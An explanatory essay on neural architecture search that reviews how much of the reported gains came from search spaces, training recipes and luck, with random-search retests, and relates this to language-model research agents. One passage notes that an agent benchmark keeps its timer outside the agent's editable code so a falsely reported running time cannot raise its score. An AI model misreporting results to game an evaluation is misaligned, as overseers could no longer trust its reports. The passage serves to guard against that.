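# What neural architecture search teaches about claims that AI systems discover better models

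## How automated architecture search works and what a discovery claim asserts

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a neural network's structure. A program tries candidate designs, scores them and keeps the best. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the late 1980s. It drew little attention until *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) described a program at Google that had designed networks rivaling the best designed by people. More than a thousand papers on the subject appeared within about two years at the start of the 2020s.

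Neural architecture search (NAS) was the first large attempt to let machines design neural networks. Language models now write and run machine-learning experiments, and their developers again report that an AI system has discovered a better model. NAS is a useful precedent because other researchers retested its claims.

### Architecture, weights and training recipe

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "frog", through many simple arithmetic operations. These operations contain adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs on example data are right. The architecture is the structure that stays fixed during training: which operations the network contains, how many layers it has, how wide they are, and which feeds into which. In an image network, the typical operations are convolution, which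 slides a small filter across the image, and pooling, which replaces a patch of neighbouring values with their maximum or average.

Choosing among network structures by hand is slow because there are so many. Le and Zoph (2017) estimate about ten billion candidates for a typical ten-layer network in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*.

How well a network performs depends on both its architecture and its training recipe. The recipe includes how long training lasts, how the size of the weight adjustments changes over time, and whether the network also trains on altered copies of the data. Two networks with the same architecture can get quite different scores if they are trained with different recipes.

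### The two standard tests

Most early NAS papers reported results on two datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories, and the score is the percentage of images that a network labels wrongly. Penn Treebank is a body of English text on which a model predicts each next word. Its score, perplexity, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the correct next word. A perplexity of 60 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 60 words each time, so lower is better.

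Both datasets are small enough that a search could train thousands of networks on them. Google's own researchers, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), called them "small academic datasets" in *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* and wondered how the method would perform on larger ones.

An architecture search needs three sets of data. Each candidate network learns its weights from the training set. The search program then compares the candidates on a validation set, which was not used to train the weights. The researchers use the test set only at the end, to measure the winner. On CIFAR-10, Zoph and Le trained on 45,000 images, compared candidates on another 5,000, and computed the test score once, for the network that had done best in validation. A separate test set is necessary because a program that tries thousands of designs on the same 5,000 images will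 tend to favour designs that happen to suit those images.

### Search space, search strategy, performance estimation

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2019) divides every NAS system into three parts, a division that has become standard. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) uses nearly the same division with slightly different names.

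The search space is the set of designs a search can reach. People define it in advance, and it can hold anything from a few thousand designs to more than 10<sup>20</sup>. The most popular kind came from Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. They had noticed that good hand-made networks repeat the same motif many times, so they fixed the network's overall layout and let the program design only the repeated module, called a cell. Google's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018) compares this to building a house after ruling out large-scale errors such as putting the wall above the roof. A narrower space is easier to search, but it also excludes designs that its makers did not think of.

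The search strategy is the rule that decides which candidate to try next. Three families dominated the early work:

- Reinforcement learning: a second network, the controller, writes out designs, and each design's validation score acts as a reward that makes similar designs more likely in future.
- Evolution: the program keeps a population of networks, copies a good one with a small random change, and discards another to make room.
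- Gradient-based search: the choice between operations becomes a set of adjustable numbers, which the program tunes with the same calculus that it uses to train weights.

Performance estimation is how the system scores a candidate. Training every candidate in full is the most reliable method but takes the most compute, so nearly everyone uses a proxy evaluation, a substitute that takes less compute. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) trained small versions of their candidates for 25 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then enlarged the best few and trained those for 600.

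Weight sharing reduces computation more drastically. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) observed that earlier searches trained each candidate to the end, recorded its accuracy and threw the weights away. Their system, ENAS, treats every candidate as part of one large network, so candidates with the same operation in the same place share its weights. ENAS alternates between training the shared weights for one pass through the data and training the controller for about 2,000 steps with those weights frozen. After the search, it draws several designs from the controller, scores each on a single small batch of validation data, and retrains only the top scorer from scratch.

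Put formally, as White and colleagues do, the aim is to find, within a fixed budget, the architecture *a* in the search space *A* that solves

$$\min_{a \in A} L_{val}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, a).$$

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of error. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the best weights *w* for a given architecture. The outer problem is to compare architectures, each with its own best weights, on the validation set.

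### A worked case: the DARTS cell

DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018), is the best-known gradient-based method. The paper used a cell with seven nodes, each holding an intermediate version of the image. Two input nodes receive the outputs of the two preceding cells, four are intermediate nodes, and the last collects the results. Every intermediate node receives an edge from every node before it, for a total of 14 edges. Each edge takes one of eight operations: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, "identity" (pass the data on unchanged) and "zero" (no connection).

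Trying the combinations one at a time would be hopeless. DARTS instead puts all eight operations on every edge at once and blends their outputs:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})} \, o(x)$$

Each operation *o* has a number α<sub>o</sub>, and the fraction turns these numbers into shares that add up to one. The shares start out equal. The program then alternates two steps, adjusting the α's to reduce the loss on the validation data and adjusting the ordinary weights to reduce the loss on the training data. In principle, it should retrain the weights to completion after every change in the α's, but DARTS uses a single training step instead. When Liu and colleagues tuned the α's and the weights on the same images, test error rose from 2.76% to 3.56% in one variant and 4.16% in another, probably because the architecture had overfitted.

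The search ran on a small network of eight cells for 50 epochs, with half of CIFAR-10's training images held out for validation, and took about a day on one graphics processor (GPU). At the end, the program keeps only the two strongest operations other than "zero" for each intermediate node. The result is an ordinary cell, one of about a billion possible. Since DARTS designs two cells together, one that preserves the size of the image and one that halves it, there are about 10<sup>18</sup> possible pairs.

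The published test error comes from a larger network than the search trained, and from a different training recipe. Liu and colleagues ran the search four times from different random starting points, trained each of the four resulting cells from scratch for 100 epochs, and picked the one with the best validation score. Then they discarded all the weights and used that cell to build a network with 20 cells instead of eight and more than twice as many channels. They trained it for 600 epochs with several aids that the search had not used, including cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each training image. Ten such training runs gave an average test error of 2.76%, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The test set played no part in the search or the selection.

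### What the first systems cost and promised

The first searches required a great deal of compute. Zoph and Le used 800 GPUs at once and trained 12,800 architectures for CIFAR-10 alone. Within two years, weight sharing had reduced the compute needed enough for a student to run a search. The table lists the compute used for the CIFAR-10 search in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one GPU running for a day.

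| Work | Search strategy | GPU-days | Weights in final image network | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning | 22,400 | 37.4 million | 3.65% | 62.4 |
| Zoph and colleagues, NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 3.3 million | 2.65% | – |
| Real and colleagues, AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.8 million | 2.55% | – |
| Pham and colleagues, ENAS | Reinforcement learning, shared weights | 0.5 | 4.6 million | 2.89% | 55.8 |
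| Liu and colleagues, DARTS | Gradient-based, shared weights | 4 | 3.3 million | 2.76% | 55.7 |

These systems differ in search space and training recipe as well as in strategy, so the table cannot be used to rank the strategies. The four GPU-days for DARTS exclude one more GPU-day for choosing among the four cells and one and a half for the final training.

Zoph and colleagues used a cell found on CIFAR-10 to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. They reported 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design. Le and Zoph hoped the approach would let non-experts create networks for their own needs.

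### The research agent as a search

The present-day counterpart is the research agent, a language model in a loop that proposes changes to machine-learning code, runs them and reads the results. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop. An agent reads a log of earlier trials, including crashes, then states a hypothesis, turns it into a code edit and submits it. A separate program runs the edited code, measures the outcome and adds it to the log for the next agent. One of the tasks, again on CIFAR-10, is to train a network to 96% accuracy in as few seconds as possible. The timer is outside the code that the agent can edit, so reporting a false running time would not improve the agent's score.

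The three parts of NAS also apply, loosely, to agents. The search space is whatever the agent may edit. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions. In one, the agent chooses values for 14 settings within fixed ranges, such as a depth of 4 to 24 layers. In the other, it rewrites the training script freely, so nobody can list the candidates in advance.

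The search strategy combines the language model's proposals with a rule for choosing which version of the code to build on. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by that rule. The simplest rule, greedy hill-climbing, keeps an edit only if it improves the validation score, as in autoresearch, by the programmer Andrej Karpathy. Tree search can return to an earlier version and branch from there. Code evolution keeps a population of programs that a language model repeatedly rewrites, starting each round from the better ones.

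The search estimates a candidate's performance by training it briefly. Ferreira and colleagues allow five minutes per trial. Zou and colleagues allow up to 40 minutes on one GPU and 100 trials per run, during which the agent gets only validation scores. Their framework then tests the version that scored best once on held-out data. Some agents also screen edits before a full training run. In *A-Train* (2026), the agent runs small local tests to decide which edits to train in full.

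A NAS system usually kept the training recipe fixed during the search, and most of the prior knowledge about good design came from the people who wrote the search space. A language-model agent, by contrast, draws on published research from its training data and can change the architecture and the training recipe in the same edit. This gives the agent more ways to improve a model but makes it harder to identify what caused the improvement.

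### Three claims and five sources of gain

The statement that an AI system has discovered a better model can mean at least three things.

The result claim is that a particular discovered model or method is better than earlier ones. For DARTS, this claim is about the cell it found and that cell's 2.76% error.

The method claim is that the system finds better designs than a simpler method would on the same budget. The natural baseline is random search, which draws many designs at random, evaluates each and keeps the best. Zoph and Le made this comparison in 2016, as did Liu and colleagues in 2018, but Li and Talwalkar objected in 2019 that the field's random baselines were too weak.

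The speed claim is that discoveries of this kind make AI research as a whole faster by some factor. The drop from thousands of GPU-days to four concerns the compute needed for one search, so it is not a speed claim in this sense. How much it speeds up research depends on how much of that research consisted of choosing architectures.

None of these claims implies the next. If a search space is full of good cells, a few dozen random draws might include one as good as the cell the search found, in which case the result claim holds but the method claim fails. The method claim can also hold while the result claim fails, if the search easily beats random choice in a space where every network is worse than the ones people already use.

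A reported gain can also come from several places, often from more than one at once, and each needs its own test.

| Source of the gain | How it raises the score | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | People filled it with designs that mostly work | Random sampling: draw single designs, unselected, and take their average score |
| Training recipe | The new model had longer or better training than the old one | Train both models with the same recipe |
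| Search strategy | The rule finds better designs than chance would | Random search in the same space on the same budget |
| Lucky selection | The winner of many noisy trials scored above its true quality | Retrain the winner with new random seeds on data not used to pick it, and repeat the whole search |
| Leakage | Information from the final test reached the search or the candidate | Score the model on fresh data that nobody used during development |

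Only a gain from the search strategy supports the method claim. A better search space or training recipe can still produce a better model, so the result claim may still be true, but the credit belongs to whoever supplied the space or recipe. When the search is run by a research agent, the language model may have supplied part of either, which is one reason to ask what it was free to change. Lucky selection and leakage support neither claim, because the part of the score they account for should disappear when someone measures the model again on clean data.

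## How well random choice did against search algorithms

A search algorithm supports the method claim only if it finds better designs than chance would on the same budget. Researchers compare algorithms with chance in two ways, often under the same name. In *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, Lindauer and Hutter (2019) distinguish random sampling, which returns a single unselected design, from random search, which returns the best of many.

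### What each comparison can prove

Over many repetitions, random sampling scores the average of the search space. An algorithm that can't beat it has gained nothing from its search. An algorithm that does beat it finds better designs than average, but random search can do that too, by trying several designs and discarding the bad ones. A win over random sampling therefore doesn't show that the search strategy helped. A win over random search with the same compute is much stronger evidence, because it means the rule for choosing the next candidate improved results more than extra random draws would have.

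Random search becomes harder to beat as the number of draws grows. The chance that at least one of *n* draws falls in the best fraction *q* of the space is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

A single draw has a 1% chance of landing in the best 1% of designs, while 300 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Random search must then identify that design from a noisy evaluation, so its performance depends on how many designs it can evaluate and how accurately. Lindauer and Hutter advise giving it the same running time and the same evaluation method as the competing algorithm. They add that many NAS papers make neither comparison.

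### Why the early random baselines were weak

Pham and colleagues drew one random design from each of their search spaces and trained it with the same settings as the design ENAS found. On Penn Treebank, the random design had a perplexity of 81.2, against 55.8 for ENAS. On CIFAR-10, a random pair of cells had an error of 6.77%, against 3.54% for ENAS without cutout, and a random whole network had an error of 5.86%, against 4.23% for ENAS.

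These gaps are less decisive than they look, because a single random design may be unlucky and doesn't show how much random designs vary. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) later drew ten random designs for Penn Treebank from a space with the same four operations. The designs' average perplexity on validation data was 60.13, with a standard deviation of only 0.65. The training recipes differed, so 60.13 and 81.2 are not strictly comparable, but 81.2 is clearly a poor guide to what random designs can do.

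Liu and colleagues gave DARTS a harder test by training 24 random designs on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, then training the best one in full. It reached an error of 3.29%, against 2.76% for DARTS. On Penn Treebank, the best of eight random designs reached a perplexity of 59.4, against 55.7 for DARTS. Liu and colleagues called random search competitive and took this as evidence that search-space design is important, but maintained that DARTS improved on random search significantly.

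Twenty-four designs is still a small sample, but training them at about four GPU-hours each used up a budget of four GPU-days. Yu and colleagues also objected to picking the winner after a short training run, because some designs that lead early fall behind later. Li and Talwalkar pointed out that even the more thorough comparisons of the time trained every random design in full, although partial training can make random search faster by orders of magnitude.

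### Random search that drops weak candidates early

Li and Talwalkar used that observation to build a stronger baseline. Their method, ASHA, first trains each random design for one epoch. The best quarter continue until they have had four times as much training, and this step repeats up to a maximum of 300 epochs. If ASHA started with 256 designs, 64 would go on to 4 epochs, 16 to 16 epochs, 4 to 64 epochs, and one to 256. Even if every stage restarted training from scratch, the five stages would take 1,280 epochs, compared with 65,536 for training all 256 designs for 256 epochs. However, ASHA can discard a design that learns slowly at first but would have ended up best.

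Li and Talwalkar ran ASHA in the search spaces that DARTS had used. They tried more than 300 designs on Penn Treebank in two GPU-days and more than 700 on CIFAR-10 in nine GPU-days. They also reran DARTS and tested random search with weight sharing.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error, average | CIFAR-10 error, best | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | – | 2.89% | 56.3 |
| Random search with early stopping (ASHA) | 3.03% | 2.85% | 56.4 |
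| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 2.71% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 2.62% | 55.9 |

The averages come from training the final design ten times with different random seeds. ASHA's best run of the ten reached 2.85%, which beats ENAS's published 2.89%, but its average was 3.03%. ENAS has no published average to compare with this. The ENAS perplexity is also uncertain. Li and Talwalkar cite 56.3, while Pham and colleagues give 55.8. Liu and colleagues got 63.1 when they ran the public ENAS code, and 58.6 when they trained the same design with their own setup. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce 56.3 either.

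ASHA matched ENAS's results but used several times the compute of a single ENAS search, which took about half a GPU-day. It is unclear how many ENAS searches it takes to get a good design. Li and Talwalkar gave ASHA the same compute budget as DARTS, and DARTS still won on both tasks, though by much less than it had against earlier random baselines. On CIFAR-10, its lead shrank from about half a percentage point to about a quarter.

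### Random search with weight sharing

ENAS and DARTS each combined a new search strategy with shared weights, which reduced the computation needed to evaluate each design. To find out how much the strategy contributed, Li and Talwalkar kept the shared weights but chose designs at random. For each small batch of training data, their program drew a random design and updated only the weights that design used. After training, it scored thousands of new random designs with the shared weights and kept the best. They ran this four times, retrained the four winners from scratch, and chose one for the final test.

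With about the same compute as DARTS, this method had slightly better perplexity on Penn Treebank and slightly worse error on CIFAR-10. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On Penn Treebank, a second run with new seeds reached a perplexity of 56.5, compared with 55.5 in the first. On CIFAR-10, the error over six runs ranged from 2.85% to 3.00% and averaged 2.92%, so DARTS probably keeps a small advantage there.

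Some details of the setup helped random search and others hurt it. Li and Talwalkar tuned how it trained the shared weights, which lowered its average test error over four CIFAR-10 trials from 3.45% with the DARTS settings to 3.03%. However, they did not tune the final training and used settings that Liu and colleagues had chosen for the DARTS cell. On CIFAR-10, they also picked among the four trials by test error, which makes the result look a little too good, but they did the same for DARTS.

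The experiment shows that later searches needed less compute mostly because of weight sharing, which random search can use as well as any controller can. Based on this comparison, Li and Talwalkar questioned whether the complicated parts of ENAS and DARTS are necessary.

### The reproducibility audit

Li and Talwalkar also checked whether other researchers could repeat published searches. They looked at 12 papers that had introduced NAS methods at three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) since 2018. Exact reproduction requires four materials:

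- the code that runs the architecture search;
- the code that trains and tests the final network;
- documentation of any tuning of the final network's training settings;
- the random seeds for both the search and the final training.

None of the 12 papers supplied its random seeds. Six came with code for both the search and the final network, one with code for only the final network, and five with neither. Without the search code and seeds, an outsider can train the published design but cannot confirm that the search would have produced it.

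Exact reproducibility is hard to achieve, even for Li and Talwalkar, whose own ASHA results depend on the order in which parallel training jobs finish. They therefore distinguish it from broad reproducibility, which means getting a similar result from a fresh run with new seeds. DARTS did well by this measure. Li and Talwalkar's rerun gave an average error of 2.78%, compared with the published 2.76%, and a perplexity of 55.9, compared with 55.7. But 10 of the 12 papers reported only the best design they had found, presumably from a single search, so nobody could tell how much those methods' results would vary between runs.

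### Ten searches against ten random designs

Yu and colleagues asked how good an algorithm's typical output is. They ran each algorithm ten times from different random seeds and took the design each run chose. For every seed, they also drew one design at random from the same space. They then trained all the designs for the same length of time with the same settings. The baseline is random sampling, which involves no selection and requires no search compute.

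The comparison with random sampling covered ENAS, DARTS and NAO (neural architecture optimization). NAO learns to predict a design's score from a numerical code for the design, then changes the code to raise the predicted score. Each p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference from random sampling at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | p-value | Penn Treebank validation perplexity | p-value |
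|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 96.44% ± 0.19 | – | 60.13 ± 0.65 | – |
| NAO | 96.86% ± 0.17 | below 0.01 | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 0.02 |
| ENAS | 96.79% ± 0.11 | 0.01 | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 0.73 |
| DARTS | 96.62% ± 0.23 | 0.20 | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 0.62 |

On Penn Treebank, ENAS and DARTS were indistinguishable from random sampling, and NAO was significantly worse. The best single design in the experiment, with a perplexity of 57.60, was randomly sampled. But ten runs are too few to prove the methods equal, and the DARTS runs varied so much that a true advantage of one perplexity point could easily have gone undetected.

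In Yu and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, two of the three algorithms did better than random sampling. ENAS led by 0.35 percentage points and NAO by 0.42, and chance is an unlikely explanation for either lead. Yu and colleagues summarise these results as similar to random too, but 0.4 points is not negligible by the field's standards, because the published cell-based results from 2017 and 2018, from ENAS to AmoebaNet, lay within about a third of a point of one another. A fourth algorithm, BayesNAS, did worse than random sampling, averaging 95.99%.

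Even the significant leads do not establish the method claim, because random sampling is an easier baseline to beat than random search. The best of the ten random designs had a test score of 96.74%, above the DARTS average and within about a tenth of a point of the ENAS and NAO averages. That score slightly overstates how well random search would do, since it is the highest of ten test scores. Still, it suggests that a random search over as few as ten designs might have come close to all three algorithms.

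*Neural Architecture Search in operational context*, a 2021 case study in remote sensing, compared DARTS cells with random ones for labelling regions of overhead images. In this practical application too, random search performed about as well as DARTS.

### Poor search or a space without bad designs?

A tie with random sampling can mean that the algorithm searches badly, or that almost every design in the space is about equally good. Yu and colleagues then used spaces where they knew the true quality of every design to separate the two explanations.

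The language-modelling experiment used a search space reduced to 32 designs. Each was trained ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours in total. None of the search algorithms found the best design in any of its ten runs. ENAS picked the same mediocre design every time, and DARTS never picked one of the top five.

For images, they used a published collection of 423,624 designs with known accuracies. The best of ten NAO runs ranked 19,552nd, the best DARTS run 57,079th and the best ENAS run 96,939th. From such a rank *r*, one can work out the chance that the algorithm's best design beats all of ten random draws:

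$$\left(1-\frac{r}{423{,}624}\right)^{10}.$$

This comes to 0.62 for NAO, 0.24 for DARTS and 0.07 for ENAS. NAO's learned predictor contributed little to its figure, because its final choice was always one of the designs it had drawn at random at the start. So these algorithms did search badly, at least in this space.

The same experiment contains the best evidence for the algorithms. Yu and colleagues suspected that shared weights ranked the candidates poorly, so they gave the ENAS and NAO samplers each candidate's true accuracy instead. The chance of beating ten random draws rose from 0.07 to 0.90 for ENAS and from 0.62 to 0.92 for NAO. With accurate scores, then, both strategies learn something useful about which designs are good. But ten random draws are an easy baseline here, because the improved samplers learned from fully trained candidates and a fair comparison would allow random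 search just as many. Training those candidates would have taken a lot of computation without the existing collection.

### Evolution and local search on exhaustive benchmarks

Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) published the collection of known accuracies in *NAS-Bench-101*. They trained each of about 423,000 cells on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four training lengths, which took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips. A search algorithm can now look up a candidate's score in a table instead of training the candidate, so researchers can run a search hundreds of times, as a fair comparison with random search requires.

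Ying and colleagues ran each algorithm 500 times. Regularized evolution, the strategy behind AmoebaNet, overtook random search after about 25 evaluated designs. It reached random search's final score about five times faster and then kept improving. Two methods that fit a statistical model to past results, SMAC and BOHB, did equally well. Reinforcement learning overtook random search at about the same point but improved more slowly, and another model-based method, TPE, did no better than random search. The winning algorithms had an advantage because Ying and colleagues tuned most algorithms on the benchmark itself, whereas random search has no settings to tune.

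In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Wen, Liu and colleagues found that random search averaged 93.66% test accuracy even with 2,000 trained designs, about half a percentage point below the 94.18% of an ideal search. A good strategy can close that gap with much less compute. *Accuracy Prediction with Non-neural Model for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes a method that uses decision trees to predict accuracy. To find the best design in a table of candidates, the method evaluated on average 22 times fewer designs than random search and 8 times fewer than regularized evolution.

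*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) provides a smaller table, which records how 15,625 network cells performed on three image datasets. Dong and Yang ran evolution and random search 500 times each on CIFAR-10, then looked up how the chosen cells performed on all three datasets.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
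| Regularized evolution | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
| Best cell in the table | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |
| ResNet | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |

On each dataset, evolution closed about a third of the gap between random search and the best available cell. The advantage is real but small compared with the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviations were 0.30 points for evolution and 0.36 for random search. If the scores were normally distributed, a single run of evolution would lose to a single run of random search about one time in three, so a paper that reports one run of each could easily get the order wrong.

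Algorithms that relied on shared weights mostly did worse than random search on this benchmark. DARTS reached 54.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ENAS reached 53.89%. DARTS had converged on a cell in which every connection passes the data on unchanged. Dong and Yang suggest that this may have happened because its settings were chosen for a different search space.

Local search, also called hill-climbing, is simpler than evolution and can also beat random search. It takes five lines of code. It starts from a random design, evaluates every design that differs by one operation or connection, moves to the best of these, and repeats until no neighbour is better. White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, tested it on NAS-Bench-101 in 200 runs of 300 evaluations each. It performed about as well as Bayesian optimisation, a much more elaborate method.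 When the researchers averaged the repeated trainings of each design to reduce noise, local search beat every other algorithm they tried, including evolution and random search.

Hill-climbing works there because similar designs tend to have similar accuracies. Noise in the scores hides this pattern by creating false peaks. On CIFAR-10 in NAS-Bench-201, White and colleagues started local search from every one of the 15,625 cells, and 47.4% of the starts led to the best cell with averaged scores, compared with only 6.71% with ordinary single-run scores.

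Local search's wins may depend on the small size of the tables. *Local Search is State of the Art for Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks*, a blog post about an earlier version of the same research, reports that local search did worse than random search in the far larger DARTS space. The later version reports good results in that space, but it uses accuracies predicted by a statistical model because there are too many networks to train them all. Predicted accuracies may well be smoother than real ones, which would favour local search.

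### What parity with random choice implies

When an algorithm only matches random search, the method claim fails for that algorithm, in that space and on that budget. The same strategy may still be useful elsewhere, because its value depends on how rare good designs are. Yu and colleagues suggest that people had constrained the standard spaces so much that even arbitrary designs performed well, and in such a space no strategy can beat random search by much. In NAS-Bench-101, however, Ying and colleagues calculate that a random draw has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding one of the very best designs. Random search would need about 35,000 draws for an even chance of finding one, so a better strategy has much more room to improve on it.

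Li and Talwalkar propose reporting such gains as a "multiple of random search", meaning how many times as much compute random search would need to match the new method. A multiple of one means the search strategy adds nothing. For evolution on NAS-Bench-101, the multiple is about five when the target is random search's final score.

The claim that a search algorithm found a good network can be true even if the algorithm did no better than random choice. Yu and colleagues retrained the DARTS cell that Liu and colleagues had published, and it reached 97.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best of the ten cells from Yu and colleagues' own DARTS runs reached 96.80%. The published cell is therefore a good network, even though a typical DARTS run in their experiment did not clearly beat a random draw. The cell that Li and Talwalkar found by random search with weight sharing also averaged 97.15%. Someone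 who needed an image classifier could have used either cell, and the accuracy of the DARTS cell is not evidence that finding it required DARTS.

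## How the search space and training recipe produce the gain

Randomly chosen designs do well in the standard NAS search spaces because most of the designs in them are good. Much of the accuracy of both searched and random designs comes from the search space, which people defined, and from the training recipe. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) measured how much the search space and training recipe contribute, and how much the search adds, in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*.

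### Eight methods against the average design

Because NAS methods differ in search space and training recipe, Yang and colleagues compared each method with random sampling in that method's own space. They ran the search eight times with different random seeds, drew eight designs at random, and trained all sixteen networks with the method's own recipe. The score is the relative improvement,

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_{method} - Acc_{random}}{Acc_{random}},$$

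where each accuracy is an average over eight networks. A better space or recipe raises both accuracies, so the difference between them mostly reflects the search. An RI of zero means that the search found designs no better than average.

The benchmark covered eight methods, including Yang and colleagues' own MANAS, and five image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 categories), and photographs of sports (Sport8), indoor scenes (MIT67) and flowers (Flowers102).

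| RI, in % | DARTS | PDARTS | NSGANET | ENAS | CNAS | MANAS | StacNAS | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.37 | −3.44 | −0.89 | −0.20 | 2.87 | −0.01 |
| Sport8 | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.67 | −1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.05 |
| MIT67 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 0.13 | −0.66 | 1.48 | 0.05 | −1.53 |
| Flowers102 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 0.47 | −2.48 | 0.70 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

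The 40 scores range from −3.44 to 2.87, with a median of 0.24. Thirteen are negative, meaning the searched designs were worse on average than random ones. Each score compares only eight searched networks with eight random ones, so scores very close to zero, such as −0.01, are effectively ties. Only PDARTS, a variant of DARTS, scored above zero on all five datasets.

Seven of the eight methods beat random sampling on CIFAR-10, but on the other datasets the eight methods did so in only 20 of 32 cases. Their developers had tuned them on CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues mostly kept those settings, so retuning might have improved the other results. Retuning would also have made the searches take longer, and none of the developers had reported how long tuning took.

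CNAS has the highest score on CIFAR-10. Its searched designs beat its random ones by 0.69 percentage points, which implies that the random ones averaged about 93.2%:

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{0.69}{93.2} = 0.74.$$

The searched designs therefore averaged about 93.9%, which was poor for CIFAR-10 at the time. CNAS trains its final networks for 200 epochs, compared with 600 for DARTS. RI is useful for judging a search, but it doesn't show which method produces the best network.

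### Why random DARTS designs are accurate

Yang and colleagues also drew 214 random designs from the DARTS space and trained each in full with the DARTS recipe. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96.18% to 97.56% and averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The cell that Liu and colleagues published reached 97.24%, less than one standard deviation above this average. Some of the spread is noise, since retraining a design with a new seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average.

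Such a narrow range limits what any search can achieve. A method that always returned a design as good as the best of the 214 would have an RI of only

$$100 \times \frac{97.56 - 97.03}{97.03} = 0.55.$$

PDARTS had an RI of 0.52 on CIFAR-10, although with a slightly different training recipe. A low RI in this space is therefore only weak evidence that a method searches badly.

Next, Yang and colleagues tried to make the space worse. They replaced its efficient convolutions with plain ones, some with very large filters, and kept only max pooling, the unchanged connection and "no connection" from the original operations. They trained 56 random designs from this space with the same recipe. Average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, so they concluded that the fixed structure around the operations mattered more than the operations. However, the new networks were less efficient, because plain convolutions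 use more weights to do a similar job.

Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022), in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, identified what good designs in the DARTS space have in common. They collected more than 50,000 designs, most of them from over ten search methods, and analysed the top 5%. Of these, 98.5% contained a residual link, which carries a cell's input unchanged past an operation and adds it to the result. Only about half of random designs would have one. Residual links were already well known from ResNet, a hand-designed network. Yang and colleagues' poor set of operations still allowed them, which may be why it did so little damage.

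Wan and colleagues then generated random designs that followed two rules. Both inputs of the main cell had to pass unchanged to its first intermediate node, and all other operations had to be one of two kinds of separable convolution, an efficient type of convolution. Two of these designs, enlarged and trained in full, had errors of 2.27% and 2.29% on CIFAR-10. Nine published cells from search algorithms, retrained in the same way, had errors between 2.27% and 2.92%, so the two random designs did about as well as the best of them.

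### How much the training recipe adds

To measure the effect of the recipe, Yang and colleagues trained eight random DARTS designs with ten recipes. The simplest was 600 epochs with no extras. The most elaborate lasted 1,500 epochs and added cutout, automatically chosen image distortions, random removal of connections during training, an extra output partway through the network, and more channels. Accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between these two recipes, compared with 0.69 points for the best search result on CIFAR-10. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random designs reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

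The extra channels make the network larger, so not all of the three points come from training. But a single change to the recipe can have a large effect. When Zoph and colleagues added cutout to the training of a NASNet-A network, its CIFAR-10 error fell from 3.41% to 2.65%. That 0.76-point drop is more than twice the difference between the best and worst published errors among NASNet-A, AmoebaNet-B, ENAS and DARTS.

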